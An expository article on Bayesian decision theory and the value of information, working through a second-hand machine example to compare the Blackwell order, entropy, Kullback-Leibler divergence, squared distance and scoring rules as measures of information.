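# Measuring the amount of information in Bayesian decision problems

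## Decisions, beliefs and the value of an experiment

Bayesian decision theory is the study of how a person who holds probabilities about an unknown fact should choose among actions and revise those probabilities when evidence comes in. The value of a source of information to somebody who faces a particular choice is exactly the rise in payoff that the person can expect from using it. The amount of information in the source, however, has no single measure. Some measures are based on how far beliefs move, others on the number of observations or the cost of producing the evidence, and two measures can rank the same pair of sources in opposite orders. The choice of measure also affects whether information has diminishing returns, as most goods do.

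The formal study of the value of information goes back at least to the statistician David Blackwell's work around 1950. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, traces its development from Blackwell through Dennis Lindley to Morris DeGroot. Lindley applied Claude Shannon's mutual information, which is the expected fall in entropy (Shannon's measure of uncertainty). DeGroot generalised Shannon's quantities to whatever losses a decision-maker faces.

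### A machine that may be bad

A buyer is deciding whether to buy a second-hand machine, which is either good or bad. The machine's quality is the *state*, the unknown fact on which the payoff of each action depends. Buying gains 1 if the machine is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Declining gives 0 either way. Before any inspection, the buyer believes the machine is good with probability 0.3. This belief is the *prior*.

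Write x for the probability of "good" that the buyer holds at a given moment. Buying then has an expected payoff of x × 1 + (1 − x) × (−1), which is 2x − 1. Declining still gives 0, so the most the buyer can expect at belief x is

V(x) = max(0, 2x − 1).

This is the *value function*, the highest expected payoff attainable at each belief. It is zero up to x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. At the prior, buying would bring −0.4 on average, so the buyer declines and V(0.3) = 0. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) show in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that any problem with two states and two actions, each action right in one of the states, can be described after a change of units by a single cutoff belief at which the best action changes, which is 0.5 in this example.

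Now a mechanic offers a test that is right 80% of the time, so a good machine passes with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The test is an *experiment*, which in this theory means any source of signals, even a rumour. A table of the probability of each signal in each state describes an experiment completely.

Of 1,000 machines like this one, 300 would be good and 700 bad. If 240 of the good machines and 140 of the bad ones pass, there are 380 passes, so a buyer who sees a pass should give probability 240/380, or about 0.63, to the machine being good. Of the 620 machines that fail, 60 are good, so after a fail the probability drops to 60/620, or about 0.097. These probabilities after a signal are called *posteriors*, and the division that produces them is Bayes' rule.

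The average of the posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior: 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.097 = 0.3. This holds for every experiment. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, explains the intuition with a question: if you expect more information to change your mind, why have you not changed it already? A buyer who expects to be more optimistic on average after the test should not hold a belief of 0.3 before it.

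The converse also holds. For any collection of posteriors, with probabilities attached, that averages to the prior, some experiment produces it. Liang constructs the experiment by running Bayes' rule backwards. The probability of a signal in a given state is the posterior probability of that state multiplied by the overall probability of the signal, then divided by the prior probability of the state. Suppose the desired posteriors are 0 and 0.5, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The more favourable signal must appear with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 when the machine is good, and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 when it is bad. A test that passes every good machine and three in seven bad ones therefore produces these posteriors. Because such an experiment always exists, economists often ignore the signals and identify an experiment with its *distribution of posteriors*.

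### What the test is worth

After a fail the buyer declines, as before. After a pass the buyer buys, with an expected payoff of 2 × 0.632 − 1 = 0.263. A pass has probability 0.38, so the expected payoff with the test is 0.38 × 0.263 = 0.10, against 0 without it. The difference, 0.10, is the *value of information*, defined as the expected payoff with the experiment minus the expected payoff without it. Among the thousand machines, buying every one that passes brings 240 gains and 140 losses, a net gain of 100, or 0.10 per machine. Perfect information would bring 300 gains and no losses, so it is worth 0.3.

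For a test that is right with probability q in both states, buying on a pass yields 0.3q − 0.7(1 − q) = q − 0.7. The test is worth that amount if it is more than 70% accurate. Below that it is worth nothing, even though it changes the buyer's beliefs. For example, a pass on a test that is right 65% of the time raises the probability of "good" from 0.3 to 0.44, but the buyer still declines. The lenient test is also worthless, even though it proves the machine bad four times in ten. The buyer would have declined a bad machine anyway, and a pass only makes the buyer indifferent between buying and declining.

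De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that, in general, information has positive value exactly when it has a positive probability of leading to a posterior at which an action that was optimal at the prior is no longer optimal. The machine buyer's choice stays the same for posteriors from 0 to 0.5, so a test has value only if it can produce a posterior above 0.5.

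Frankel and Kamenica also value a single piece of news after it has arrived. They take the payoff of the action that is now best and subtract the payoff of the action that looked best before, calculating both at the new belief. By this measure, a pass in the 80% test is worth 0.263 and a fail is worth 0, and their probability-weighted average is again 0.10. The value of news can change abruptly when the initial belief crosses the cutoff. If the cutoff is one half, news that moves a belief from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth a good deal, but a move from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing because the decision-maker was already taking the right action.

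### Why free information never hurts

The graph of V has a kink at one half and bends upwards there. A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. The value function is convex in every decision problem, with any number of states and actions. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives a short proof. At any mixture of two beliefs, some action is best. Its expected payoff there is the same mixture of its expected payoffs at the two beliefs, because expected payoffs are linear in probabilities. At each of the two beliefs, this action does no better than the best action for that belief, so the value at the mixture is at most the mixture of the values.

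Plotted against the belief, each action's expected payoff is a straight line (a flat surface when there are more than two states), and the value function is the upper edge of these lines. De Lara and Gossner illustrate this with two states and three useful actions. The first action pays 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, the second pays 2 in both, and the third pays 0 in the first state and 2.5 in the second. If p is the probability of the second state, the value function follows 3(1 − p) until p = 1/3, stays flat at 2 until p = 4/5, and then rises along 2.5p. A cautious action like the second creates a wide band of beliefs in which small pieces of news don't change the best action.

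Convexity implies that the value of information is never negative. An experiment replaces the prior with a set of possible posteriors whose average is the prior, and the average of a convex function over those posteriors is at least its value at the prior. A simpler argument is that the buyer can always ignore the test result and decline as planned.

The guarantee has three conditions. First, the information must be free; a buyer who pays 0.12 for the 80% test ends up worse off. Second, the decision-maker must be alone, because a rival or a seller who knows that the buyer has seen a test may act differently and leave the buyer worse off. Third, the decision-maker must update on what they observe. Xu describes a driver who considers changing lanes while a truck in the next lane brakes, perhaps because a hidden car is cutting in. Without seeing the truck, the driver stays in lane, for an expected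 loss of 0. A driver who sees the brake lights but keeps the old probabilities about the hidden car changes lanes, for an expected loss of 0.02. A driver who draws the right inference about the hidden car stays in lane and avoids this added loss.

### Better for everyone

The figure of 0.10 depends on the buyer as well as the test, and a buyer with different stakes would arrive at a different figure. The *Blackwell order* avoids this dependence by ranking one experiment above another when every decision-maker does at least as well with it, whatever the payoffs and prior. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) took this idea of "more informative" from H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and S. Sherman, and connected it with a condition that does not refer to decisions.

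Garbling an experiment means passing its signal through noise that does not depend on the state. If a clerk receives the result of a 90% accurate test and reports the opposite one time in eight, the clerk's report is only 80% accurate, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. Forgetting a result is also a form of garbling. In Liang's example, somebody runs a test twice and loses the second result, which leaves one run of the test. Blackwell's theorem states that one experiment is at least as good as another for everyone if and only if the other is a garbled version of it.

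One direction of the equivalence is easy to prove. Anyone who observes the original signal can add the noise themselves, and so can imitate any strategy that the garbled signal allows. Liang proves the other direction as follows. For a given set of actions, each experiment makes certain plans feasible, where a plan is a table giving the probability of each action in each state. The feasible plans form a convex set. If experiment B is not a garbling of experiment A, then for some set of actions B allows a plan that A cannot reproduce. A flat surface separates that plan from the set of plans feasible under A. Using the surface's coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which B is strictly better than A, so A is not better for everyone. In 1951 Blackwell proved the easy direction in general but the harder one only for two states, and left the remaining cases open. Blackwell (1953),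 in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the equivalence and removed the restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

The theorem is powerful but often does not apply. In the machine example, suppose a second mechanic offers a strict test that no bad machine passes and only half of the good ones pass. A pass proves the machine good. After a fail, the probability of "good" is 0.15/0.85, about 0.18. Suppose also that a second buyer, with the same prior, gains 6 from a good machine and loses 1 on a bad one. This buyer's cutoff is 1/7, about 0.14, so without a test they buy and expect 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 = 1.1.

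| Test | Good machine passes | Bad machine passes | Belief after a fail | Belief after a pass | Worth to first buyer | Worth to second buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |

The first buyer prefers the strict test because it lets them buy without ever making a mistake. The strict test is useless to the second buyer, who goes ahead even after a fail because 0.18 is still above the cutoff. A fail in the 80% test does stop the second buyer, which avoids 0.56 in expected losses but forgoes 0.36 in gains. Neither test is better for everyone, so the Blackwell order does not rank them.

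Blackwell found that, for tests with two signals and two states, one test ranks above another exactly when its lower posterior is at least as low and its upper posterior at least as high. Neither the 80% test nor the strict test ranks above the other, because the 80% test's lower posterior is lower but the strict test's upper posterior is higher. Börgers sets out the check for any number of signals. It uses the shortfall, which is the expected amount by which the posterior falls below a chosen threshold. The better experiment must have at least as large a shortfall at every threshold. The 80% test has the larger shortfall at a threshold of 0.15 (0.033 against zero), but the strict test has the larger one at 0.5 (0.275 against 0.25).

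Like the tests, the two buyers cannot be ranked. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that one person values every experiment at least as highly as another does, at every prior, exactly when the first person's value function minus the second's is convex. The second buyer's value function is max(0, 7x − 1). Subtracting either buyer's function from the other's gives a function that is not convex, so neither buyer always values information at least as highly as the other.

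Pairs of experiments that cannot be ranked also arise in statistical sampling, not only with second-hand machinery. Blackwell's example is a statistician who knows how common each of two traits is in a population and wants to learn whether the traits are independent or linked in one particular way. The statistician can sample from any of four groups: people with the first trait, people without it, people with the second trait, and people without the second. Sampling from the rarest group is best for every decision-maker, but two of the other three options cannot be ranked against each other except in special cases. With three states, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can destroy a ranking. Blackwell considers a yes/no test whose chance of "yes" is 0, 1/2 and 1 in the three states. It ranks above another yes/no test only if that test's chance of "yes" in the middle state is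 exactly the average of its chances in the other two.

### What follows for any measure of amount

An *amount of information* would assign a number to every experiment, so any two experiments could be compared. But the first buyer prefers the strict test and the second prefers the 80% test, so whichever test gets the larger number, one buyer will prefer the test with the smaller number.

A measure cannot give equal numbers to every unranked pair of experiments and still give the higher number to the better of two ranked ones. For example, a test that is right 85% of the time has posteriors of 0.07 and 0.71, which are more extreme in both directions than those of the 80% test, so it is at least as good for everyone and strictly better for some. Like the 80% test, it is unranked against the strict test. A measure that tied all unranked pairs would therefore give the 80% and 85% tests the same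 number as the strict test, and so the same number as each other, even though the 85% test is better. Any measure that follows the ranking must therefore, in some cases, put one experiment above another that some decision-maker would prefer.

Liang makes the point about variance, a natural measure of how widely the posteriors scatter. The Blackwell order leaves some pairs of experiments unranked, but variance ranks every pair, so the two orders cannot coincide. For the machine, the variance of the posterior is 0.067 under the 80% test and 0.086 under the strict one. The strict test therefore contains more information as measured by variance, yet the second buyer would still pay nothing for it. The same holds for the *divergences*, the wider class of measures of how far a belief has moved. These measures can still be useful, but the choice of measure has consequences, so whoever makes it has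 to defend it.

### Three meanings of "parametrisation"

Asking whether information has diminishing returns requires a scale on which to order experiments. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, index a family of experiments by one number, with zero standing for no information, and remark that in the abstract this number may have no obvious natural units. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, whose 1984 theorem gives conditions under which the first small amount of information is worth nothing, had already written that the marginal productivity of information depends "on the way the quantity of information is measured". Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, starts from that remark. Discussions of this dependence often use the word "parametrisation", which can refer to three separate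 choices.

It can mean the scale for the unknown fact. For example, an engineer may record a machine's reliability as failures per year or as years between failures. The choice doesn't change the machine or the evidence about it, but it can change a measure that depends on the size of the numbers, such as variance.

The "amount of information" can refer to the units used to label a fixed family of experiments. For example, a mechanic whose test grows more accurate the longer it runs may label each version of the test by its running time in hours or by its percentage of right answers. Changing the labels doesn't change the experiments or their values, but it can make a graph of value against amount steepen instead of flattening out.

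It can also mean the choice of which experiments belong to the family. One mechanic may offer tests that are equally reliable on good and bad machines, while another offers only tests that no bad machine passes. As Whitmeyer notes, many different distributions of posteriors can carry the same amount of information. The same amount on the same measure can therefore be worth more from one mechanic than from the other.

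## Measures of how far a belief has moved

A buyer who holds the same belief after an inspection as before it has learned nothing about the machine. This suggests measuring the information in a signal by how far it moves the belief, and the information in an experiment by the average movement over its signals. Some of the common formulas for this movement match what the news is worth in a decision, but the most obvious one, the plain distance between the probabilities before and after the signal, does not.

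### One change of belief, three numbers

Suppose a buyer thinks a machine is good with probability 0.1 and runs a test that is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability to 0.5. Here q is the prior probability that the machine is good, and p is the posterior.

*Absolute distance* is |p − q|, which is 0.4 here. *Squared distance* is (p − q)², or 0.16. (With more states, the usual version adds up the squared changes for all of them. With two states this would only double the figure.) The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

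p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which comes to 0.5 × 2.32 − 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.74. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin.

*Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* explains this formula in terms of surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. Someone still at the prior would be surprised by 3.32 bits if the machine turned out good and by 0.15 bits if it turned out bad. The two outcomes are equally likely under the posterior, so that person's average surprise is 1.74 bits. Someone who has updated to 0.5 would be surprised by 1 bit either way. The divergence, 0.74 bits, is the extra surprise expected for someone who ignores the test. It depends on the direction of the move, and the reverse move, from 0.5 to 0.1, measures 0.53 bits.

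### The fall in entropy can be negative

Entropy is the surprise that people should expect given their own belief. At belief x it equals −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which is zero at certainty and peaks at 1 bit when x = 0.5. Another way to score a signal is to subtract the entropy after it from the entropy before it.

The pass raises the buyer's probability that the machine is good from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The "gain" is therefore −0.53 bits, because the buyer was fairly sure that the machine was bad and now thinks good and bad are equally likely. The same effect occurs when neuroscientists measure what a neuron's response reveals about a stimulus. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* explains that weak evidence of a rare stimulus can raise entropy even though it makes the belief more correct.

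The puzzle disappears in the average over both test results.

| Result | Probability | Posterior | Fall in entropy (bits) | Kullback-Leibler (bits) | Squared distance | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.18 | 0.50 | −0.53 | 0.74 | 0.160 | 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.14 |

The expected fall in entropy and the expected divergence are both 0.21 bits, the test's Shannon information. They are equal for every experiment and every prior, so either can measure the information in the whole test, but they split the total differently between the signals. *Novel Brain Complexity Measures Based on Information Theory* reports a result by DeWeese and Meister that the Kullback-Leibler split is the only one that is always positive.

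The difference matters when someone estimates the value of a source from a sample of the posteriors it has produced. Frankel and Kamenica point out that averaging the falls in uncertainty and averaging the divergences both give unbiased estimates. But only the first method can give a negative estimate, which must be wrong because the value cannot be negative.

### Tying a measure to a decision

Many formulas are zero when a belief stays the same and positive when it moves. To narrow them down, Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information *valid* if there is some decision problem in which it equals the value of each piece of news, as defined in the previous section. The problem can have any payoffs, but the same problem must work for every prior and every posterior.

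They treat measures of uncertainty the same way. A measure is valid if it equals what some decision-maker loses by not knowing the state. The first machine buyer, who gains or loses 1, expects max(0, 2x − 1), but would expect x if the state were going to be revealed before the decision. The cost of uncertainty is the difference, which is the smaller of x and 1 − x. At the earlier prior of 0.3 it is 0.3, and the 80% test lowers it to 0.2 on average. This reduction of 0.1 equals the value of the test.

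Their first theorem describes the valid measures of information without reference to decisions. A measure is valid if and only if it meets three conditions: it is zero for news that leaves the belief unchanged, it is never negative, and when somebody sees two experiments one after the other, its expected total is the same in either order. The fall in entropy fails the second condition, as the example of the pass showed.

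The third condition, *order-invariance*, reflects the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same final belief whatever order the evidence arrives in. It requires the totals for the two orders to match only in expectation. If they had to match for every particular pair of signals, only a measure that is zero everywhere would meet all three conditions.

The test for a measure of uncertainty is simpler. The second theorem states that such a measure is valid if and only if it is zero at certainty and concave, meaning that its graph never passes below a straight line between two of its points. Concavity ensures that no experiment raises uncertainty on average. Chen and Waggoner (2017) argue in *Informational Substitutes* that this is the one essential property of such a measure, because if more information sometimes raised it on average, it would not be measuring uncertainty.

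### Why plain distance fails

Absolute distance meets the first two conditions but fails the third, as a simple example shows. If the buyer's prior is 0.5, an 80% accurate signal moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2, a distance of 0.3 either way. If the buyer then learns the state, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.2 with probability 0.8 and falls by 0.8 with probability 0.2, an average distance of 0.32. By symmetry, the average is the same from 0.2, so the total is 0.62. If the buyer learns the state first, the belief moves by 0.5 and the signal then adds nothing, so the total is 0.50.

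Under squared distance, the 80% signal has a value of 0.3² = 0.09. Then learning the state for certain adds an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, for a total of 0.25. Learning the state in one step gives the same total, 0.5² = 0.25.

The gap for absolute distance has no upper limit. Suppose an inspector releases the evidence in instalments that each move the belief up or down by 0.01. Getting from 0.5 to certainty then takes 2,500 steps on average, so the distances add up to an average of 25, fifty times as much as for immediate disclosure. The squared distances still add up to an average of 0.25.

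An inspector whose fee depended on absolute distance would therefore have reason to work slowly. Frankel and Kamenica prove that, among payment rules that pay nothing for unchanged beliefs and never charge the seller, the valid measures are exactly the ones that never reward delay. These rules leave the seller indifferent to timing, because a rule that strictly favours prompt disclosure in one case must favour delay in another.

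Other distances share this problem with absolute distance. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical points, and is never shorter by a detour than by the direct route. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no metric on beliefs is valid. Squared distance is valid, but it is not a metric because a detour can be shorter. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 measures 0.64 directly, but only 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 through 0.5.

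The total information from two experiments does not depend on their order, but how it divides between them often does. Chen and Waggoner give two extreme cases. In the first, two signals both reveal the state, a fair coin toss. Whichever comes first carries 1 bit, and the other carries none. In the second, the state is whether two independent coin tosses differ. One toss alone carries no information about this, and the second then carries a full bit. They call signals *substitutes* when each adds less the more one already knows, and *complements* when each adds more. For a commuter wondering about rain, a barometer reading and a glance at the sky are partial substitutes, while temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close. Chen and Waggoner find that only trivial signals, such as the duplicated one, are substitutes in every decision problem, so whether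 returns diminish usually depends on the decision as well as the evidence.

### Valid measures as gaps under a tangent

The third theorem gives the general form of a valid measure, which follows from the three conditions alone. For a measure d(p, q) that meets them, let H(q) be the expected amount of information, measured by d, from learning the state exactly when the prior is q.

Now compare two orders of events. In the first, the buyer sees some experiment and then learns the state. The expected total is the average of d(p, q) plus the average of H(p), since the buyer learns the state from the posterior p. In the second, the buyer learns the state first, which measures H(q), and the experiment then adds zero. Order-invariance makes the totals equal, so

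average of d(p, q) = H(q) − average of H(p).

The expected information is thus the expected fall in H, and H is a measure of uncertainty.

For a single signal, d(p, q) can still differ from H(q) − H(p), just as the Kullback-Leibler divergence differs from the fall in entropy. But the discrepancy has to average out to zero for every experiment at that prior. Only a straight line through zero at q does this, because the posteriors always average to q. Hence, for some slope s that may depend on the prior,

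d(p, q) = H(q) + s × (p − q) − H(p).

The first two terms define a straight line that touches the graph of H at the prior, and d is the gap between this line and the graph at the posterior. Because d is never negative, the line never passes below the graph. The line must therefore be a tangent, which makes d the *Bregman divergence* of H.

For residual variance, H(x) = x(1 − x), the formula simplifies to (p − q)². In the example, H(0.1) is 0.09 and the slope is 0.8, so the tangent reaches 0.41 at 0.5. The graph is at 0.25 there, which leaves a gap of 0.16. For entropy, the tangent starts at 0.47 with a slope of 3.17 and reaches 1.74 at 0.5, where the graph is at 1. The gap of 0.74 bits is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The correction adds 1.27 bits to the gain of −0.53 to give 0.74, and it cancels with the correction for the fail when each is weighted by its probability. Entropy has only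 one tangent at each belief short of certainty, so no other correction keeps the value of every signal from being negative. This is why DeWeese and Meister found the measure to be unique.

Frankel and Kamenica conclude that measures of information and uncertainty have to be chosen together. If information is to equal the expected fall in uncertainty, somebody who measures uncertainty by entropy has to use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and somebody who uses residual variance has to use squared distance. They also give a quick check for smooth formulas. If the second derivative of a measure with respect to the posterior depends on the prior, the measure is not order-invariant. The second derivative of squared distance is 2, whatever the prior. For the fourth power of the distance it is 12(p − q)², which depends on the prior, so smoothing out absolute distance with a power other than the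 square can make the measure depend on the order in which information arrives.

### The decision behind a measure

Frankel and Kamenica show how to construct a decision problem for each of these measures. The decision-maker's action is to report a probability a that the machine is good. When the true state is revealed, the decision-maker loses the amount that d assigns to a move from a to certainty of that state.

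For squared distance, the loss from reporting a is (1 − a)² if the machine is good and a² if it is bad, a penalty meteorologists call the Brier score. Someone who believes 0.5 minimizes their expected loss by reporting 0.5, which gives 0.25. Keeping the old report of 0.1 would give an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. The news was therefore worth 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, the squared distance between 0.1 and 0.5.

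For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the true state. An honest report of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and the stale report has an average loss of 1.74 bits, so updating on the news lowers the average loss by 0.74 bits.

A payment scheme of this kind is a *scoring rule*, and it is *proper* if an honest report is always among the best ones. The recipe fails for absolute distance because its scoring rule is not proper. The loss from reporting a would be 1 − a for a good machine and a for a bad one. With a belief of 0.6, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.48, but a report of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.40. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states more generally that squared distance elicits the mean of a person's distribution, while absolute distance elicits the median. For a quantity that is either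 0 or 1, the mean is the probability that it is 1, but the median is the more likely of the two values.

Conversely, Chen and Waggoner turn any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. The decision-maker reports a belief, and an assistant takes the best action for that belief and passes on the payoff. Misreporting can't lead the assistant to an action with a higher expected payoff. The machine buyer's problem is therefore a scoring rule, but a crude one, because reports of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same purchase. Chen and Waggoner use this equivalence to show that, in any decision problem, the extra value of a second signal is an expected Bregman divergence between the beliefs after and before it.

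The same measure can arise from more than one decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica note that entropy also arises when someone chooses a code to keep messages short on average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then how much longer messages are on average when the code was designed for the wrong probabilities.

*An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) extends the link between divergences and decisions to unknown quantities on a continuous scale. The paper applies it to the sale of data for Bayesian linear regression, where the value of a dataset is its information gain relative to the data the buyer already has. In one of its examples, a buyer wants to predict the sum of two unknown coefficients and starts with a variance of 2. Two data points reduce the variance to 2/17, and so does their average alone. The difference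 between the two points leaves the variance at 2, because it is informative only about a combination of the coefficients that this buyer does not need.

### Which decisions a measure counts

With two states, a valid measure has a more concrete meaning. As the previous section explained, a choice between two actions depends on a cutoff belief r. In Frankel and Kamenica's standard version, acting gains 1 − r if the machine is good and loses r if it is bad, so acting is better when the probability that the machine is good is above r. News that moves the belief across r is worth the distance from r to the new belief, and other news is worth nothing.

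They show that every decision problem with two states is equivalent to a weighted collection of these cutoff problems. The proof uses the graph of the cost of uncertainty. For a single cutoff problem, the graph is a triangle whose slope drops by 1 at r. For a weighted sum of these triangles, the slope drops at each cutoff by that cutoff's weight, so you can read the weights from the bends in the graph. In De Lara and Gossner's three-action example, the slope of the value function goes from −3 to 0 to 2.5, so the problem is equivalent to a weight of 3 on the cutoff 1/3 and a weight of 2.5 on the cutoff 4/5. The first machine buyer's problem has a weight of 2 on the cutoff 0.5, and the second's has a weight of 7 on the cutoff 1/7.

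On a smooth graph the bend is spread out, and the weight at r is the rate at which the slope falls there. The slope of x(1 − x) is 1 − 2x, which falls at a rate of 2 everywhere, so squared distance puts the same weight on every cutoff. The slope of entropy, in natural logarithms, falls at a rate of 1/(r(1 − r)), so the weight is 4 at a cutoff of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01.

Someone has a cutoff of 0.01 if one mistake is 99 times as bad as the other, as when deciding whether to evacuate a building because of a faint smell of smoke. Entropy gives such decisions great weight. Moving a belief from 0.5 to 0.6 and moving it from 0.01 to 0.11 have the same squared distance, 0.01. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.03 bits for the first move and 0.24 bits for the second, because the second crosses the heavily weighted low cutoffs.

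Choosing a measure therefore means choosing how much weight to give each decision. Frankel and Kamenica place the two standard measures in one family, with weights proportional to r(1 − r) raised to a power. Power 0 gives residual variance and power −1 gives entropy. Above −1 the weights have a finite total, so one can treat them as the probabilities of facing each cutoff. A person equally likely to face any cutoff values news in proportion to the squared distance it moves their belief. At −1 the total becomes infinite, so no population of decision-makers with ordinary, finite stakes has entropy as its average loss from uncertainty. The log score also involves infinite stakes, since it gives an infinite penalty for reporting a probability of zero for something that then happens.

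Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin's test of whether people update rationally involves the same choice. If a series of beliefs follows Bayes' rule and ends in certainty, its squared movements must add up, on average, to the residual variance of the first belief. If the average is higher, people are overreacting or their beliefs are wandering. Other valid measures give similar tests with different weights. A test that used only the cutoff 0.5 would count only moves that cross it, so it would miss large swings between 0.6 and 0.9. Frankel and Kamenica consider equal weights the most natural choice here.

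The main argument for entropy is a different property, the chain rule. Under this rule, the uncertainty about two unknowns together equals the uncertainty about the first plus the uncertainty expected to remain about the second once the first is known. Chen and Waggoner note that entropy is the only concave measure that obeys this rule. That is a strong reason to use entropy when amounts of information about different things have to add up, but a buyer who faces one decision about one machine has no particular need for the rule.

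### Numbers for whole experiments

The three conditions apply to a measure that scores every move from every prior. A less demanding goal is to assign a number to each experiment from one given prior. Azrieli and Lehrer (2004), in *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure*, ask when such numbers could be the payoffs that a Bayesian decision-maker gets from the experiments. They find that the number for an experiment must be a probability-weighted average of numbers attached to its posteriors, and that merging several signals into one must never raise it. Together these two requirements amount to averaging some convex function over the distribution of posteriors.

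The first requirement excludes some measures that rank experiments as some decision-maker would but give the wrong amounts. One is the standard deviation of the posterior, which ranks experiments exactly as the variance does. Compared with having no information, a source that reveals the state half the time and is otherwise silent must be worth half as much to everybody as full revelation. With a prior of 0.5, the standard deviation of the posterior is 0.35 for this source and 0.5 for full revelation, a ratio of 71%. The variance gives the correct ratio of 50%.

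Absolute distance passes Azrieli and Lehrer's test because |p − q| is a convex function of the posterior when the prior is fixed. From a prior of 0.5, the average distance equals the value of information to someone who wins a prize of 1 for guessing the state correctly. The 80% signal raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3, which is also how far the belief moves. Absolute distance failed in the two-stage example because the starting point changed. Measuring the second distance from 0.8 amounts to switching to a new decision problem with a cutoff at 0.8, so no single decision problem accounts for both stages. Researchers can therefore use absolute distance without contradiction to compare one-off experiments from a common prior, but not to add up information over time.

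Azrieli and Lehrer also show that a problem with a finite number of actions gives a function made of flat pieces, like the machine buyer's. Squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence have smoothly curved functions, so only a problem with infinitely many actions, such as choosing a probability to report, can match either of them exactly.

Each convex function ranks all experiments, and different functions can rank them differently. One experiment is above another in the Blackwell order exactly when every convex function ranks it at least as high. In Azrieli and Lehrer's account, entropy respects the Blackwell order only because it is concave, so any other convex or concave function would do as well.

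### When one decision-maker values all information more

Whitmeyer's condition for one person to value all information at least as highly as another is that the first person's value function minus the second's is convex. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, gives this condition an economic meaning by proving that it holds if and only if the first person's problem is equivalent to the second's plus a separate decision about the same state, with the two payoffs added. The main step of the proof is that a convex difference is itself the value function of some decision problem, which is the one to add.

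For example, a firm that employs both machine buyers and collects both payoffs values every experiment at least as highly as either buyer does. It values the 80% test at 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and the strict test at 0.15 + 0 = 0.15.

With two states, one person values all information at least as highly as another if and only if the first has at least as much weight at every cutoff. A forecaster who faces the log score in natural logarithms has a weight of at least 4 at every cutoff, and one who faces the Brier-type penalty above has a weight of 2, so the first values every experiment at least twice as highly. Tripling the second forecaster's stakes raises the weight to 6. Neither forecaster then values every experiment at least as highly as the other does, because the log score has a weight below 6 near 0.5 and above 6 near 0 and 1.

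Adding an option to the same decision can make information less valuable. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor treats an injured hand that may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture, and can only apply a cast or do nothing. If the insurer also covers surgery, which is best only when a displaced fracture is very likely, no information loses value. If the insurer instead covers exercises, a middle course that is better than doing nothing for a fracture but worse for a sprain, some information becomes worthless. A doctor who was undecided between a cast and doing nothing would have found any evidence useful, but now prescribes exercises, and weak evidence doesn't change that choice.

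The machine buyer would be in the same position with an option to rent, gaining 0.2 from a good machine and losing 0.1 on a bad one. Two weights would replace the weight of 2 at the cutoff 0.5: a weight of 0.3 at 1/3, where renting becomes worthwhile, and a weight of 1.7 at about 0.53, where buying becomes better than renting. News that moves the belief from 0.45 to 0.52 would no longer change the buyer's decision, so it would be worth nothing.

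## When two measures rank the same experiments differently

Squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence both respect the Blackwell order, so they can rank two experiments differently only if that order leaves the pair unranked. Their rankings can differ even for two simple tests of a single yes-or-no fact.

### A noisy test and a mostly silent one

Suppose a machine is good or bad with equal probability. Experiment N (for "noisy") always gives a verdict, which is right 80% of the time in either state. Experiment S (for "silent") reveals the state with probability 0.3 in either state and otherwise returns a blank. N therefore produces posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that the machine is good, each half the time. S produces posteriors of 1 and 0 with probability 0.15 each, and leaves the belief at 0.5 with probability 0.7.

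The expected squared distance for N is 0.09, as in the previous section. S moves the belief by 0.5, but only three times in ten, so its expected squared distance is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. By this measure N contains more information. Shannon information reverses the order. The buyer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and N reduces this to 0.722 bits whatever the verdict, a gain of 0.278 bits. S removes the whole bit three times in ten, for an average gain of 0.300 bits.

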